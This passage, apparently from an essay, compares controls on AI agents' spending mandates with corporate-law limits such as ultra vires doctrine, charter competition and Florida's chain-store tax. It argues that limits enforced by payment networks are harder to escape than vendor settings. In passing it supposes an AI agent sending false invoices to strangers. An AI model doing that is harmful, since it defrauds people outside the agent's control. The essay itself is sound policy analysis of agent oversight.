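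Software could also make it reasonable to expect outsiders to know the limits. English courts assumed that a coke merchant had read his customer's memorandum, though hardly any merchant would have. Under Google's payment protocol, a merchant's program can compare each order with the signed mandate in a fraction of a second. A merchant who skipped that check would have a much weaker complaint than the coke merchant had.

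But a proxy would not have restrained the rubber company. The company would have written thirty permissions into the mandate, and the proxy would have allowed all thirty. Bell Houses' clause would be an even weaker limit. If a mandate permits whatever the agent thinks is good for the business, the proxy has to rely on the agent's opinion and will rarely have a reason to block an action. If most shopkeepers accept their vendor's template, a vendor whose agents stop less often may also win customers from one whose agents stop more often.

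Vendors could then compete as New Jersey and New York did, but faster. Michigan's legislature had to pass a law each time it raised its ceiling, whereas an owner can widen a mandate in a minute or move her instruction to another vendor in an afternoon. Customers who have lost money may look for a stricter product, so competition may not always favour the loosest limits. But strangers who receive an agent's false invoices don't choose its vendor, so their losses may have little effect on which vendors succeed.

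The chain-store case suggests that a limit is harder to escape when it depends on where a company operates rather than where it is chartered. Florida's tax applied to any company that ran stores in the state, so a New Jersey charter didn't help. An independent shop paid $5 a year, while a chain with 100 stores in one county paid an average of $25.20 per store. Roberts, writing for the majority, struck down an extra charge on chains with stores in more than one county, but held that a state could raise the fee with the number of stores. Taxes of this size didn't stop chains from coming to dominate US retailing, but a company had to pay them or leave the state.

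The US rule that makes brokers control their customers' trading limits works on the same principle, because it applies no matter where the customer bought her trading program. Payment networks, email providers and wholesalers could also set limits for any AI agent that uses their services. An owner who switched her agent's vendor to escape a limit on unsolicited invoices would still face the same limit at the payment company. That company would have to decide how many invoices to allow, even though it earns a fee on each one paid.
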